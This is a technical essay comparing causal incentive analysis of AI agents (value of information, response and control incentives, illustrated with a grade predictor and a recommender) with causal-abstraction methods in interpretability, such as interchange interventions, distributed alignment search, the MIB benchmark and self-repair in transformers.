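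Suppose that half the applicants went to well-funded schools, and that 80 per cent of these applicants get high grades, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The model scores one point for each correct guess of "high" or "low". It gets 80 per cent right if it observes the school and 50 per cent if it doesn't, so observing the school is worth 0.3 points per applicant. Observing race as well would not improve its guesses, because in this example race affects grades only through the school. We can also see this in the graph, because after we add an arrow from race to the predicted grade, high school still blocks every path by which race could be informative.

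### What an optimal decision responds to

A policy *responds* to a variable *X* if, for some setting of the noise, an intervention do(*X* = *x*) would change the decision. There is a *response incentive* on *X* if every optimal policy responds to it. The policy cannot adapt to this intervention, so response incentive is the concept here closest to patching, in which a researcher changes something upstream of a fixed function and checks whether the output changes.

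The *minimal reduction* of a graph is the graph without the arrows from nonrequisite observations to the decision. A graph admits a response incentive on *X* if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from *X* to the decision, so *X* must either be a requisite observation or lie upstream of one. In the grade example, the reduction deletes the arrow from gender and keeps the one from high school. The path race → high school → predicted grade remains, so the graph admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

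Response incentives bear directly on *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that the decision would have been the same if the person's race or gender had been different. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy violates this standard if and only if there is a response incentive on the attribute. Race and gender both have a path to the decision, which is enough to make unfairness possible, but accurate prediction can require unfairness only with respect to race.

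Their remedy is to stop the model from observing the high school, which removes the only path from race to the prediction. With the invented numbers, this lowers accuracy from 80 to 50 per cent. It also gives race a value of information it did not have before. Suppose applicants come from two racial groups of equal size, and 90 per cent of one group but 10 per cent of the other attended well-funded schools. A model that learned applicants' race could now predict 74 per cent of grades correctly. Everitt and colleagues warn that a model may gain such access by accident, through an input that turns out to be correlated with race.

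Value of information and response incentives can therefore each occur without the other. Carey and colleagues give the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. Knowing the altitude would still be valuable, but the pilot cannot respond to it. In safety work, a response incentive is often desirable, for instance on a shutdown button.

### What an agent would gain from controlling

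A variable has *value of control* if the agent could do better by choosing the function that sets it:

max_π E_π[*U*] < max_{π, g} E_π[*U*_g]

Here *g* is a new function for *X* that uses only the causes *X* already has. In Carey's coin game, controlling the coin is worth 0.5 to a player who cannot see it, because the player could make it always land heads. A graph admits value of control for *X* if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from *X* to a utility node. This path may run through the decision. For example, Mr Jones might value controlling the forecast because he could make it more accurate. He would gain nothing from controlling when his newspaper arrives, because the arrival time affects the grass only if he lets it influence his watering.

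The grade model would gain from controlling grades, since they would be easy to predict if every student got the same one. But its predictions do not affect grades, so it has no instrumental control incentive on them. Leaving out accuracy itself, the tests pick out these variables:

| Concept | Condition on the graph | Model observes the school | Model does not observe the school |
|---|---|---|---|
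| Value of information | *X* is requisite after adding an arrow from *X* to the decision | High school, education, grade | Race, high school, education, grade |
| Response incentive | Directed path from *X* to the decision in the minimal reduction | Race, high school | None |
| Value of control | Directed path from *X* to utility in the minimal reduction | Race, high school, education, grade | Race, high school, education, grade |
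| Instrumental control incentive | Directed path from the decision through *X* to utility | None | None |

### Soundness and completeness

A graphical test for an incentive is *sound* if, whenever it rules the incentive out, no model with that graph has it. The test is *complete* if, whenever it does not rule the incentive out, at least one model with that graph has it. All four tests in the table are sound and complete for graphs with one decision. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), a forerunner of *Agent Incentives*, states that an optimal policy need never depend on a nonrequisite observation, but that for any requisite observation there is some probability distribution under which every optimal policy must depend on it.

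To prove soundness for response incentives, suppose the minimal reduction has no directed path from *X* to the decision. Take any optimal policy, pick one possible combination of values for the nonrequisite observations, and have the agent always act as though it had observed those values. The grade model, for example, could treat every applicant as a woman. The new policy is as good as the old one because the nonrequisite observations carry no information about the relevant utility once we know the decision and the requisite observations. (The definition covers them one at a time, but a standard property of d-separation extends this to all of them together.) The new policy uses none of the arrows that the reduction deletes, so no intervention on *X* can change its decision. A response incentive requires every optimal policy to respond to *X*, so there is no response incentive on *X*.

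To prove that the graphical test is complete, Everitt and colleagues must construct a model with the incentive for every graph that the test does not exclude. In a simple case, a hidden variable *S* is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent chooses *D* from −1, 0 and 1, and its utility is *S* × *D*. It observes *W* = *X* × *S*, where *X* is normally 1, so the optimal policy is *D* = *W*, which always gives a utility of 1. If we set *X* to 0, *W* is always 0 and no longer reveals the sign of *S*. The decision can then match *S* only by chance, so it must change for at least one value of *S*. For paths with colliders, Everitt and colleagues split the information between observations. One observation gives the sign of a first hidden variable, and another shows only whether the first and second have the same sign. Neither helps alone, but their product gives the sign of the second, which the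 agent has to match.

Because completeness requires only one such model for each graph, a graph that admits an incentive may describe a system that lacks it. If well-funded schools were no better than the others, the grade example could have the same graph, but the model would have no incentive to respond to race. An observation can also be informative without changing the best decision. Suppose 90 per cent of students from well-funded schools and 60 per cent of the others got high grades. The best guess would be "high" for both groups.

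Carey notes that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the graph admits it. One suggestion is to adapt the proof that variables which a graph does not d-separate are dependent in almost all models. A result that strong cannot hold for this grade model, because the school is useful only if the two rates of high grades fall on opposite sides of 50 per cent, and two rates drawn at random between 0 and 100 per cent fall on the same side half the time. Almost any difference between schools would be useful to a model that had to report a probability and scored higher the closer it came.

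The absence of a response incentive also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Once the grade model can't observe the school, half its guesses are right whatever it does. Predicting high grades for men and low grades for women is then an optimal policy, even though the graph rules out a response incentive on gender. Training could produce this policy without anything in the graph indicating the risk.

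### Graph tests inside a network

Carey suggests using response incentives to ask which observations and weights would influence an optimal agent's decision, but adds that a full treatment would have to measure how much influence each one has. In a transformer, the graph alone rules out very little, because all the layers share a residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In 9,504 of the 10,296 pairs of heads (92 per cent), the two heads are in different layers and so have an arrow between them, which means that conditioning on other variables can never d-separate them.

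The one clear exception is the full state of the residual stream after any one layer, taken at every token position. Later layers receive everything through the residual stream, so this state d-separates everything before it from everything after it. This has little practical use, because the separating set is everything the network passes on at that point.

The minimal reduction doesn't help either. It deletes arrows on the assumption that an optimal agent can ignore useless observations, but an attention head has no utility, and training may leave it sensitive to inputs it could ignore without hurting performance. The structural causal models of Everitt and colleagues also have independent noise variables. In a network, the words of a prompt correspond to these variables, but they are rarely independent. To apply d-separation to activations, a researcher would have to vary the words independently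 or add their common causes to the graph.

The tests become more useful once researchers have established a sparse circuit. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for supplying a missing name, some attention heads steer others away from copying the repeated name. If the steering heads affect the answer only through the copying heads, changing the steering heads while holding the copying heads fixed should leave the answer unchanged. Researchers can test this directly, and if the answer changes, the circuit is missing a path.

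Value of information also applies in its original sense to a monitor that reads a network's activations and tries to predict its output. The monitor is an agent with observations and an objective, and the network is part of its environment. If the circuit is correct and the monitor already reads everything that feeds directly into the output, reading components further upstream would not improve its predictions.

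These arguments are only as reliable as the circuit they are based on. In a causal graph, a missing arrow means there is no direct effect, but in a circuit it usually means the effect was small enough to leave out, and many small effects can add up. The simplest account of induction heads, for example, left out most of the effect. A researcher would use d-separation to decide which experiments to run, and patching to test how far the predictions hold.

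### What a patching researcher has to learn

Researchers first need to learn to ask what an observation reveals, as well as what intervening on it would change, as with Mr Jones's forecast. A researcher used to fixed weights may also delete an input and treat the measured loss of performance as the input's value. This overestimates the value if a retrained system could have made up part of the loss from its other inputs.

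Another habit to unlearn is relying on a single example. One trained network that responds to race does not establish a response incentive or an instrumental control incentive. Ruling out an incentive from the graph requires an argument that holds for every model with that graph.

Experience with interventions helps in drawing the graph. Everitt and colleagues compare two models in which a variable *W* copies the decision *D*, one with *U* = *W* + *D* and the other with *U* = 2*D*. The two models produce the same data under every policy, but the agent has a reason to control *W* only in the first. An interpretability researcher would know to set *W* independently of *D* and check whether *U* changes, though this test requires a system that already exists.

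Patching one component while the rest stay fixed is also poor preparation for problems with several decisions or agents, where the incentive at one decision can depend on the policy at another. Carey describes a lock that opens when an agent sets two dials to 9. The agent has a reason to control the second dial if the first is at 9, but not if the first is at 8. An analyst who treats the other decisions as ordinary variables can safely rule incentives out, but learns less about whether they are present. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives a complete test for several decisions, provided that the agent forgets only what is no longer useful to it. Finding a complete test for other graphs was still an open problem in 2024. With several agents, fixing everyone else's policy can give the wrong answer. Everitt and colleagues point out that an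 adversary who knows you have more information may behave more cautiously, so the extra information can leave you worse off.

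## Choosing the variables of a causal model

A graphical test can only find incentives that involve the variables in the graph. If the recommender's diagram has no node for users' opinions, the test can't reveal an incentive to change them. Interpretability researchers must also choose their variables, and they have many more candidates, since a variable could be a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or a pattern spread over thousands of neurons. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal work on interpretability, criticizes researchers for often leaving their basic causal units undefined.

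The two fields check their choice of variables differently. Incentive analysts mostly argue from a system's design. Interpretability researchers can propose a small causal model, match its variables to parts of the network, and test whether the model and the network respond similarly to interventions. The theory behind these tests is causal abstraction.

### When two causal models agree

Causal abstraction is a relation in which a simple causal model gives the same answers to interventions as a more detailed one. Call the detailed model L and the simple one H. For a neural network, L has a variable for every activation, and H might be an algorithm with three or four steps. Two maps connect them:

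- τ turns a complete state of L, with a value for every activation, into a complete state of H. Every state of H must correspond to at least one state of L.
- ω turns interventions on L into interventions on H. If one intervention on L includes another, their translations must be related in the same way.

H is an *exact transformation* of L if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

τ(L_i) = H_{ω(i)}

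Here L_i is the state of L after the intervention *i*. On the left, we intervene on the network and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and apply it to the simple model. Both must give the same state.

Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformations in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). They wrote that there is "no such thing as a 'correct' model" and gave no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a system. Their definition compares probability distributions, so it accepts some odd matches. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes an exact transformation whose high-level model leaves a cause and its effect unconnected. Suppose, similarly, that flipping a light switch always switches the light between on and off, but a coin toss decides whether the light starts on. The light is then on half the time whatever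 the position of the switch, so a model in which the switch does nothing gives the same probabilities.

Beckers and Halpern tightened the definition in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). Their τ-abstraction requires the models to agree for each setting of the outside noise, so it does not depend on a probability distribution and rules out the useless switch. They also removed the freedom to choose ω. An intervention on L translates into do(*X* = *x*) only if the low-level states it allows map onto exactly the high-level states in which *X* = *x*. In a *strong* abstraction, every intervention on H must have a counterpart in L. In a *constructive* abstraction, each high-level variable also has its own separate group of low-level variables, whose values determine its value. Leftover low-level variables are ignored. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that the groups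 matter because an exact transformation alone does not show where in the network each high-level variable is.

One neuron often contributes to several concepts, so researchers can't always give each concept its own group of neurons. *Causal Abstraction* therefore allows them to re-describe the activations in new coordinates before grouping them. The re-description must be reversible so that no information is lost. Two concepts can then occupy separate groups of coordinates even if they share all their neurons.

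### Moving a carry from one sum to another

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrates the test with two-digit addition. The hypothesis is that a language model adds the way children learn to at school. The high-level model splits each number into tens and ones. A variable called the carry is 1 if the ones add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. The last digit of the answer is the last digit of the ones' sum, and the rest is the sum of the tens digits plus the carry.

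In 17 + 25, the ones add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In 30 + 47, they add up to 7, so the carry is 0. If we use the second carry in the first sum, the simple model gives 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 for the tens and still gives 2 for the ones, so its answer is 32. An *interchange intervention* makes this swap in both the simple model and the network by setting a variable to its value on another input. In the network, the researcher takes the activations that supposedly hold the carry in a run on 30 + 47 and patches them into a run on 17 + 25. If the hypothesis is right, the network will answer 32.

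This is a demanding prediction because 32 is the answer to neither sum. Other hypotheses about the patched activations predict different answers:

| What the patched activations hold | Answer to 17 + 25 after the patch |
|---|---|
| The carry | 32 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 42 |
| The sum of the ones, including the last digit | 37 |
| The sum of the tens, before the carry | 82 |
| The whole answer | 77 |

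*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such predictions that are correct. The researcher draws many pairs of inputs, makes the swap in both models and counts how often the outputs agree. If the inputs in every pair were identical, the swap would change nothing, and the measure would reduce to ordinary accuracy. A network can answer every sum correctly and still score badly when the inputs in each pair differ.

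The number of possible swaps grows quickly. *Causal Abstraction* works through a task whose input is two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Three shapes give 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to combine an input with one source for a swap and 531,441 ways to combine it with two. A program can check all of these for a small network built by hand, but researchers who study language models have to sample them.

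The accuracy is an average, so it can hide a systematic failure. For example, a network that used the carry correctly except when the ones digits added up to exactly 10 would still score well. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) instead measures the largest disagreement between the two models. An incentive analyst, who is used to claims about every optimal policy, might prefer this stricter measure, but it would rule out almost every hypothesis about a language model.

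The choice of pairs also affects the score. In random pairs of sums, the carries match about half the time, so a patch that did nothing would be right about half the time. Mueller and colleagues therefore made half their pairs from sums with the same tens digits but different carries, such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. In these pairs, a successful swap always changes the answer to the first sum, in this example from 92 to 82. With this mixture, a patch that did nothing would score about 25 per cent.

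### Distributed alignment search

To run these tests, a researcher must know which activations to swap. Early studies tried one group of neurons after another, which is slow and fails if the variable is spread over neurons that also serve other functions. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) proposed *distributed alignment search*, which uses training to find the coordinates to swap.

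They explain it with a tiny network that computes "*p* and *q*", where each input is 1 for true and 0 for false. The network has two internal neurons:

*h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*

*h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

The network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are true. Suppose we guess that *h*₁ holds *p*. We run the network on (0, 1), where *h*₂ is 0.94, and patch in *h*₁ from (1, 1), which is 0.60. If the guess were right, the network would now output "true". But the sum is 1.54, so it outputs "false".

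The two neurons do hold *p* and *q*, but in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate the coordinates back, the first is exactly *p* and the second is exactly *q*. Swapping the first coordinate and then converting back to the original neuron values gives *h*₁ = 0.60 and *h*₂ = 1.28. These add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts.

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so the method learns it:

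1. Write down a high-level algorithm and choose a variable in it, such as the carry.
2. Choose a place in the network, such as the residual stream after one layer, and decide how many dimensions to allot to the variable.
3. Draw pairs of inputs and use the algorithm to work out what the answer should be after each swap.
4. Run the network on both inputs, rotate the two sets of activations, copy the allotted dimensions from one to the other, rotate back and let the network finish.
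5. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's and adjust the rotation to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Measure interchange intervention accuracy with the finished rotation, preferably on new inputs.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) observes that the procedure is activation patching in a different set of coordinates. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a later version that also learns how many dimensions the variable needs.

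Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the method on a small network trained on the task with two pairs of objects. The natural algorithm works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. With the best rotation of the first layer, the network agreed with this algorithm on every swap. The best score from a search over groups of neurons was 60 per cent, and the nearest alignment that kept neurons whole reached 73 per cent. These figures are for the pairs used to learn the rotation. In the third layer, the score fell to about 50 per cent, which is chance.

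A perfect score does not show that the researcher has chosen the right variable. In a second experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues studied a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed by one word, such as "sitars" and "instruments". One variable, which recorded whether the first word implied the second, matched the network perfectly. But a second rotation split this variable into two parts, one for the identity of each word, with an accuracy of up to 98 per cent. The network had apparently stored the two words side by side. When the team tried the same split on the first network's "pair matches" variable, accuracy stayed at chance, so that network had replaced the two objects with the relation between them.

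### What the MIB benchmark found

Mueller and colleagues used the addition task and several others to compare methods for locating variables. Distributed alignment search learns its coordinates from the high-level algorithm, while principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders find theirs without it. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activations vary most. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active features at a time, which produces a large dictionary of features. For these two methods, and for individual neurons, the benchmark then uses the algorithm to learn which coordinates to swap. The simplest baseline swaps the whole activation vector.

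For Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, the interchange intervention accuracies in the best layer were (in per cent):

| Method | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | Continent of a city | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 91 | 83 | 65 |
| Selected neurons | 73 | 80 | 58 |
| Selected principal components | 74 | 74 | 56 |
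| Selected autoencoder features | 65 | 72 | 55 |
| Whole vector | 68 | 62 | 45 |

Distributed alignment search did best overall. The autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons, which was disappointing because autoencoders are meant to supply better variables than neurons. However, distributed alignment search has an advantage on this benchmark, because it builds its coordinates to pass the same kind of test that the benchmark uses. It is also limited to variables that somebody has already thought of, whereas an autoencoder needs no hypothesis to produce its dictionary.

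The carry was hard to find. Llama 3.1 answers 96 per cent of the addition questions correctly, but the best method predicted the results of only 65 per cent of the swaps. In Gemma 2, a smaller model, no method got above 44 per cent, which Mueller and colleagues regard as chance. They suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a way that no rotation can isolate. The textbook example of causal abstraction may therefore be wrong about how language models add, and good performance on a task is weak evidence that a model uses the obvious algorithm.

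Later in 2025, an open competition was based on the benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that the only team to enter the contest for locating variables improved substantially on the earlier results. The team's two methods used low-dimensional and non-linear maps, which can bend the space of activations as well as rotate it. The gains could mean that networks store some variables non-linearly, or that a flexible enough map will find a variable whether or not the network uses it.

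### Maps that can match any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the second possibility is a serious problem. If the map can be any reversible function, then almost any network matches almost any algorithm for its task perfectly. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
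- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the steps of the algorithm in order.
- The network solves the task.

The addition example shows why these are enough. After the network processes 17 + 25, its activations still identify both numbers. An unrestricted map can recover the numbers, compute the carry from them and store it in a coordinate labelled "carry". When a researcher swaps this coordinate, the reverse map can produce activations that make the rest of the network answer 32. The swap succeeds even if the network never computed a carry, because the map computed it.

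The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds almost surely for a transformer with random weights, if rounding is ignored. They admit that the third can fail in theory, but note that language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs in practice.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so the team also tested whether training could find one. They repeated the experiment on pairs of objects, using non-linear maps. Accuracy fell in the third layer with rotations, as before, but was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. The apparent finding that the relations are easiest to locate in the first layer therefore depended on the choice of map. With the most complex maps, accuracy was over 80 per cent even for networks with random weights. Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map for one algorithm, which only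 copies the first object and leaves everything else to a final step. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on supplying a missing name ("Kristi gave it to"). Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size, none of which could do the task. The theorem does not cover this result, because it applies only to networks that solve the task. In the largest model, a map with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Rotations did well only as the model learned the task.

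One possible remedy is to restrict the maps to rotations, which Sutter and colleagues recommend when there is reason to think that the network stores the variable linearly. But an analysis that assumes linear storage cannot also be evidence for it. Rotations can also mislead. Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found that even a rotation could raise the accuracy of a random network if its hidden layer was far larger than its input. *Parasite Features* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, linear maps find spurious variables, which imitate the hypothesised one by linking features with no causal connection. In one of its examples, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. The paper still recommends more expressive maps when simple ones fail, along with harder tests.

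In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and compare it with older philosophical arguments that, on a loose enough definition, a rock implements every computer program. They are willing to say that a network *implements* any algorithm it can be mapped to, since the map lets a researcher control the network as the algorithm prescribes. But they deny that every such algorithm *explains* the network's behaviour, because a good explanation predicts what the network will do with new inputs or after more training.

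Their example is a child who can tell whether two shapes are related in the same way as two faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, they should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, as long as they can tell the arrows apart. If the child fails with arrows, we should doubt that they were using a general idea of sameness. Similarly, we have no reason to expect a map tailored to one set of inputs to work on others. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in an unfamiliar currency.

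They also argue that the most accurate algorithm is not always the best explanation. If a network wrongly treats one pair of different objects as the same, an algorithm that includes this error would match the network perfectly. An algorithm without the error is simpler and lets us describe the network's behavior on that pair as a mistake.

The experiments of Sutter and colleagues partly support this reply. When they trained a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. But their maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test was not enough to reveal this failure. The test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that matters for the hypothesis. For addition, a researcher might train the map on sums in which both numbers are below 50 and test it on larger numbers. Similarly, MIB's private test set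 for the missing-name task contains names and objects that do not appear in the training data.

Given this exchange, interchange intervention accuracy is hard to interpret on its own. A report of it needs to include a description of the map, the score of the same kind of map on a random network, and results on inputs unlike those used to fit the map. Even then, more than one algorithm may pass these checks, an identification problem that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines.

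### The incentive analyst's choice of variables

An incentive analyst usually has no finished system to test, so they include a variable because the designers chose it (the reward, the inputs), the system plausibly affects it (opinions), or somebody cares about it (fairness, safety). Experiments in this field also rarely test whether the diagram is correct. For example, researchers trained agents with path-specific objectives in simulated environments they had written themselves, so their graphs were correct by construction.

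Incentive analysts do have the advantage that their variables usually have a meaning outside the model. A company can survey users about their opinions, and a university can look up grades. Interpretability researchers can measure a network's carry only through a map from its activations, so the carry could much more easily be an artifact of the map.

The theory of abstraction can still help an analyst check a diagram. *Causal Abstraction* shows that any grouping of low-level variables amounts to three operations: leaving variables out, merging variables, and merging the values of a variable. Each operation can change what a diagram shows about incentives.

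Leaving a variable out can hide an incentive without making the model inaccurate. If we drop opinion from the simplified recommender, *U* = *D* + 2*O* becomes *U* = 3*D*. The new equation predicts the same clicks but cannot represent the incentive to change opinions. A model can therefore pass every test of causal abstraction and still be useless for the analyst's purpose.

Merging variables can make an incentive look worse than it is. Suppose that posts affect a user's mood and opinions, but only mood affects clicks. With separate nodes, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on mood but not on opinions. With a single node for "the user's state of mind", the recommender has an incentive on the whole node, and a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that it gains from changing opinions.

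Merging a variable's values can change the result of an incentive analysis. In the earlier example, there was no instrumental control incentive on opinion because cat videos got as many clicks as political posts (3). Suppose the analyst instead uses only two categories, "political" and "apolitical", and the second contains both cat videos and news that gets no clicks. If the analyst gives this category the average of 1.5 clicks, political posts become the only optimal choice, and the incentive appears. The analyst could have caught the error by checking whether τ and ω agree. Two interventions that both count as "show an apolitical post" lead to different numbers of clicks, so no single intervention in the simple model can represent both.

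Researchers have begun to apply this theory to models of agents. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) defines abstraction between *mechanised* causal graphs. These graphs have an extra node for the rule that sets each variable, including an agent's policy. The definition matches each high-level variable to its own set of low-level ones, as constructive abstraction does. The paper also includes an approximate version that averages errors over a fixed distribution of interventions.

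### Habits that carry over

Someone trained in interpretability will be inclined to ask whether different ways of producing the same value have the same consequences, which is a good question to ask about a diagram. If the recommender exists, the company could randomly assign users to different series of posts, find series that lead to the same measured opinions, and then show everyone the same feed. If the groups click at different rates, "opinion" as measured does not capture everything that the earlier posts changed. Incentive analysts, who tend to present a graph as given, would also benefit from reporting how well a model fits and testing it on new cases.

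Someone trained in incentive analysis is used to writing down a causal model before seeing any data. Distributed alignment search starts from such a model, and it is more informative when the researcher compares several rival models, as in the table of predictions for 17 + 25. Practice in asking what holds in *every* model with a given graph should also make an analyst quick to ask which other algorithms would pass the same test. But calling a group of activations "the carry" is a hypothesis that may be false, whereas in incentive analysis the analyst can simply define a node to represent opinion.

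Interpretability researchers, in turn, need to unlearn the habit of considering only what a system currently does. Interchange interventions use only values that some input produces, which keeps the network within its normal range. But an optimal agent may push a variable well outside the observed range, for example by making opinions more extreme than those of any current user. A search for variables that explain a system's present behaviour will also miss variables that the system does not yet affect or respond to, such as an off switch that nobody has ever pressed. An incentive analyst would include the switch in the diagram from the start.

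## What an intervention on a network's activations shows

Much of causal inference is about *confounding*, where two variables move together because a third influences both. Someone who only observes the two can mistake this for one causing the other. For example, if doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, comparing patients with and without it will make the drug look worse than it is. Randomised trials avoid the problem because chance decides who gets the drug.

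Interpretability researchers hardly face this problem. They can keep the prompt the same, overwrite one activation and run the network again, and any change in the output must come from what they overwrote.

Confounding can return in studies that only observe the network. A classifier may predict from one layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, but Joshi and colleagues point out that an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both those activations and the refusal. The choice of prompts can also reintroduce confounding. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version finds components that deal with the language. If the second prompt changed both, the researcher could not tell which change caused the effect.

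Even with good prompts, a measured effect is still hard to interpret. The intervention also affects the rest of the network, sometimes through routes the network does not otherwise use, and more than one explanation may fit the result.

### Components that compensate for one another

McGrath and colleagues measured how much each layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model contributes to factual answers, such as "baseball" after "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". To measure a layer's direct effect, they passed its output straight to the network's last step and calculated how much it added to the logit of the model's top answer. To measure its total effect, they replaced its output with its output on another prompt, recomputed the later layers, and measured the change in the same logit. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. They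 had expected it to be at least as large, because replacing a layer's output removes its direct contribution and might also disrupt later layers.

The reason was *self-repair*, which the paper calls the Hydra effect. Knocking out one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more than usual. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less.

Their toy model has an input *u*, a component *x* that copies it, and an output

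*y* = *x* + *f*(*x*, *u*)

where *f* is what later components add. For two choices of *f*, setting *x* to 0 leaves *y* unchanged:

Erasure: *f* = −*x*

Self-repair: *f* = 0 if *x* = *u*, and *f* = *u* otherwise

With *u* = 5, the output *y* is:

| | Normal run | *x* set to 0 | *x* set to 0, *f* held at its normal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 5 − 5 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Self-repair | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

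The direct effect is a loss of 5 in both cases, and the total effect is zero. In the real model, the compensation was only partial, restoring about 70 per cent of the lost logit in the middle layers. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect of the missing attention layer explained 92 per cent of the variance in how much later layers compensated.

Someone who knows Pearl's definitions can immediately describe this result as an indirect effect that opposes the direct effect and cancels much of it. But they would have no reason to expect it from the definitions alone, and some training in causal modelling would lead them to expect the opposite. Methods for inferring a causal graph from data usually assume that effects along different paths do not cancel exactly. Exact cancellation would almost never happen in a model with random parameters, but training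 does not pick a network's parameters at random.

Nobody has firmly established why self-repair occurs. Wang and colleagues, who had found backup heads in GPT-2 small, suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head.

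Perhaps 30 per cent of this self-repair came from the rescaling of the residual stream before the network computes its logits, a step that interpretability researchers often treat as a technicality. The output of a head that supports the right answer tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing the head shortens the stream, and the rescaling then enlarges what is left. If the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head makes the rescaling 2 per cent stronger, the new logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

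A small total effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda are fairly relaxed about this, because if backups restore 70 per cent of an effect, the remaining 30 per cent is usually still visible. It is harder to decide whether to credit an answer to the component that normally produces it or to the ones that would have taken over. Training in causality would be useful here, since McGrath and colleagues suggest turning to the theory of *actual causality*, which deals with what caused a particular event, including cases with a backup cause.

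### A patch that opens its own route

Distributed alignment search patches a chosen direction within a layer instead of the whole layer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead, using a network with three internal units that copies its input *x* to its output:

*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*

output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃

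Only *h*₃ carries the signal from input to output. *h*₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and *h*₂ could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose we run the network on input 1 and patch the direction midway between *h*₁ and *h*₂ with its value from a run on input 5. The patch raises both units equally until their sum matches the sum in the other run, which is 5. So *h*₁ goes from 1 to 3, *h*₂ goes from 0 to 2, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input were 5, although the patch did not change *h*₃. The patch works by using the variation in *h*₁ to activate *h*₂, a route that the unpatched network never uses.

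This can happen in real networks. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 internal activations but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its internal dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that the model uses to represent whether the repeated name comes first or second in the missing-name task. They searched an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to this task, and also the residual stream just after it. They measured how much each patch reduced the right name's logit lead over the wrong name. A reduction of more than 100 per cent puts the wrong name ahead on average.

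| What they patched | Reduction in the right name's lead (%) | Answers switched to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8 | 0 |
| The direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same direction without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5 | 63.1 |

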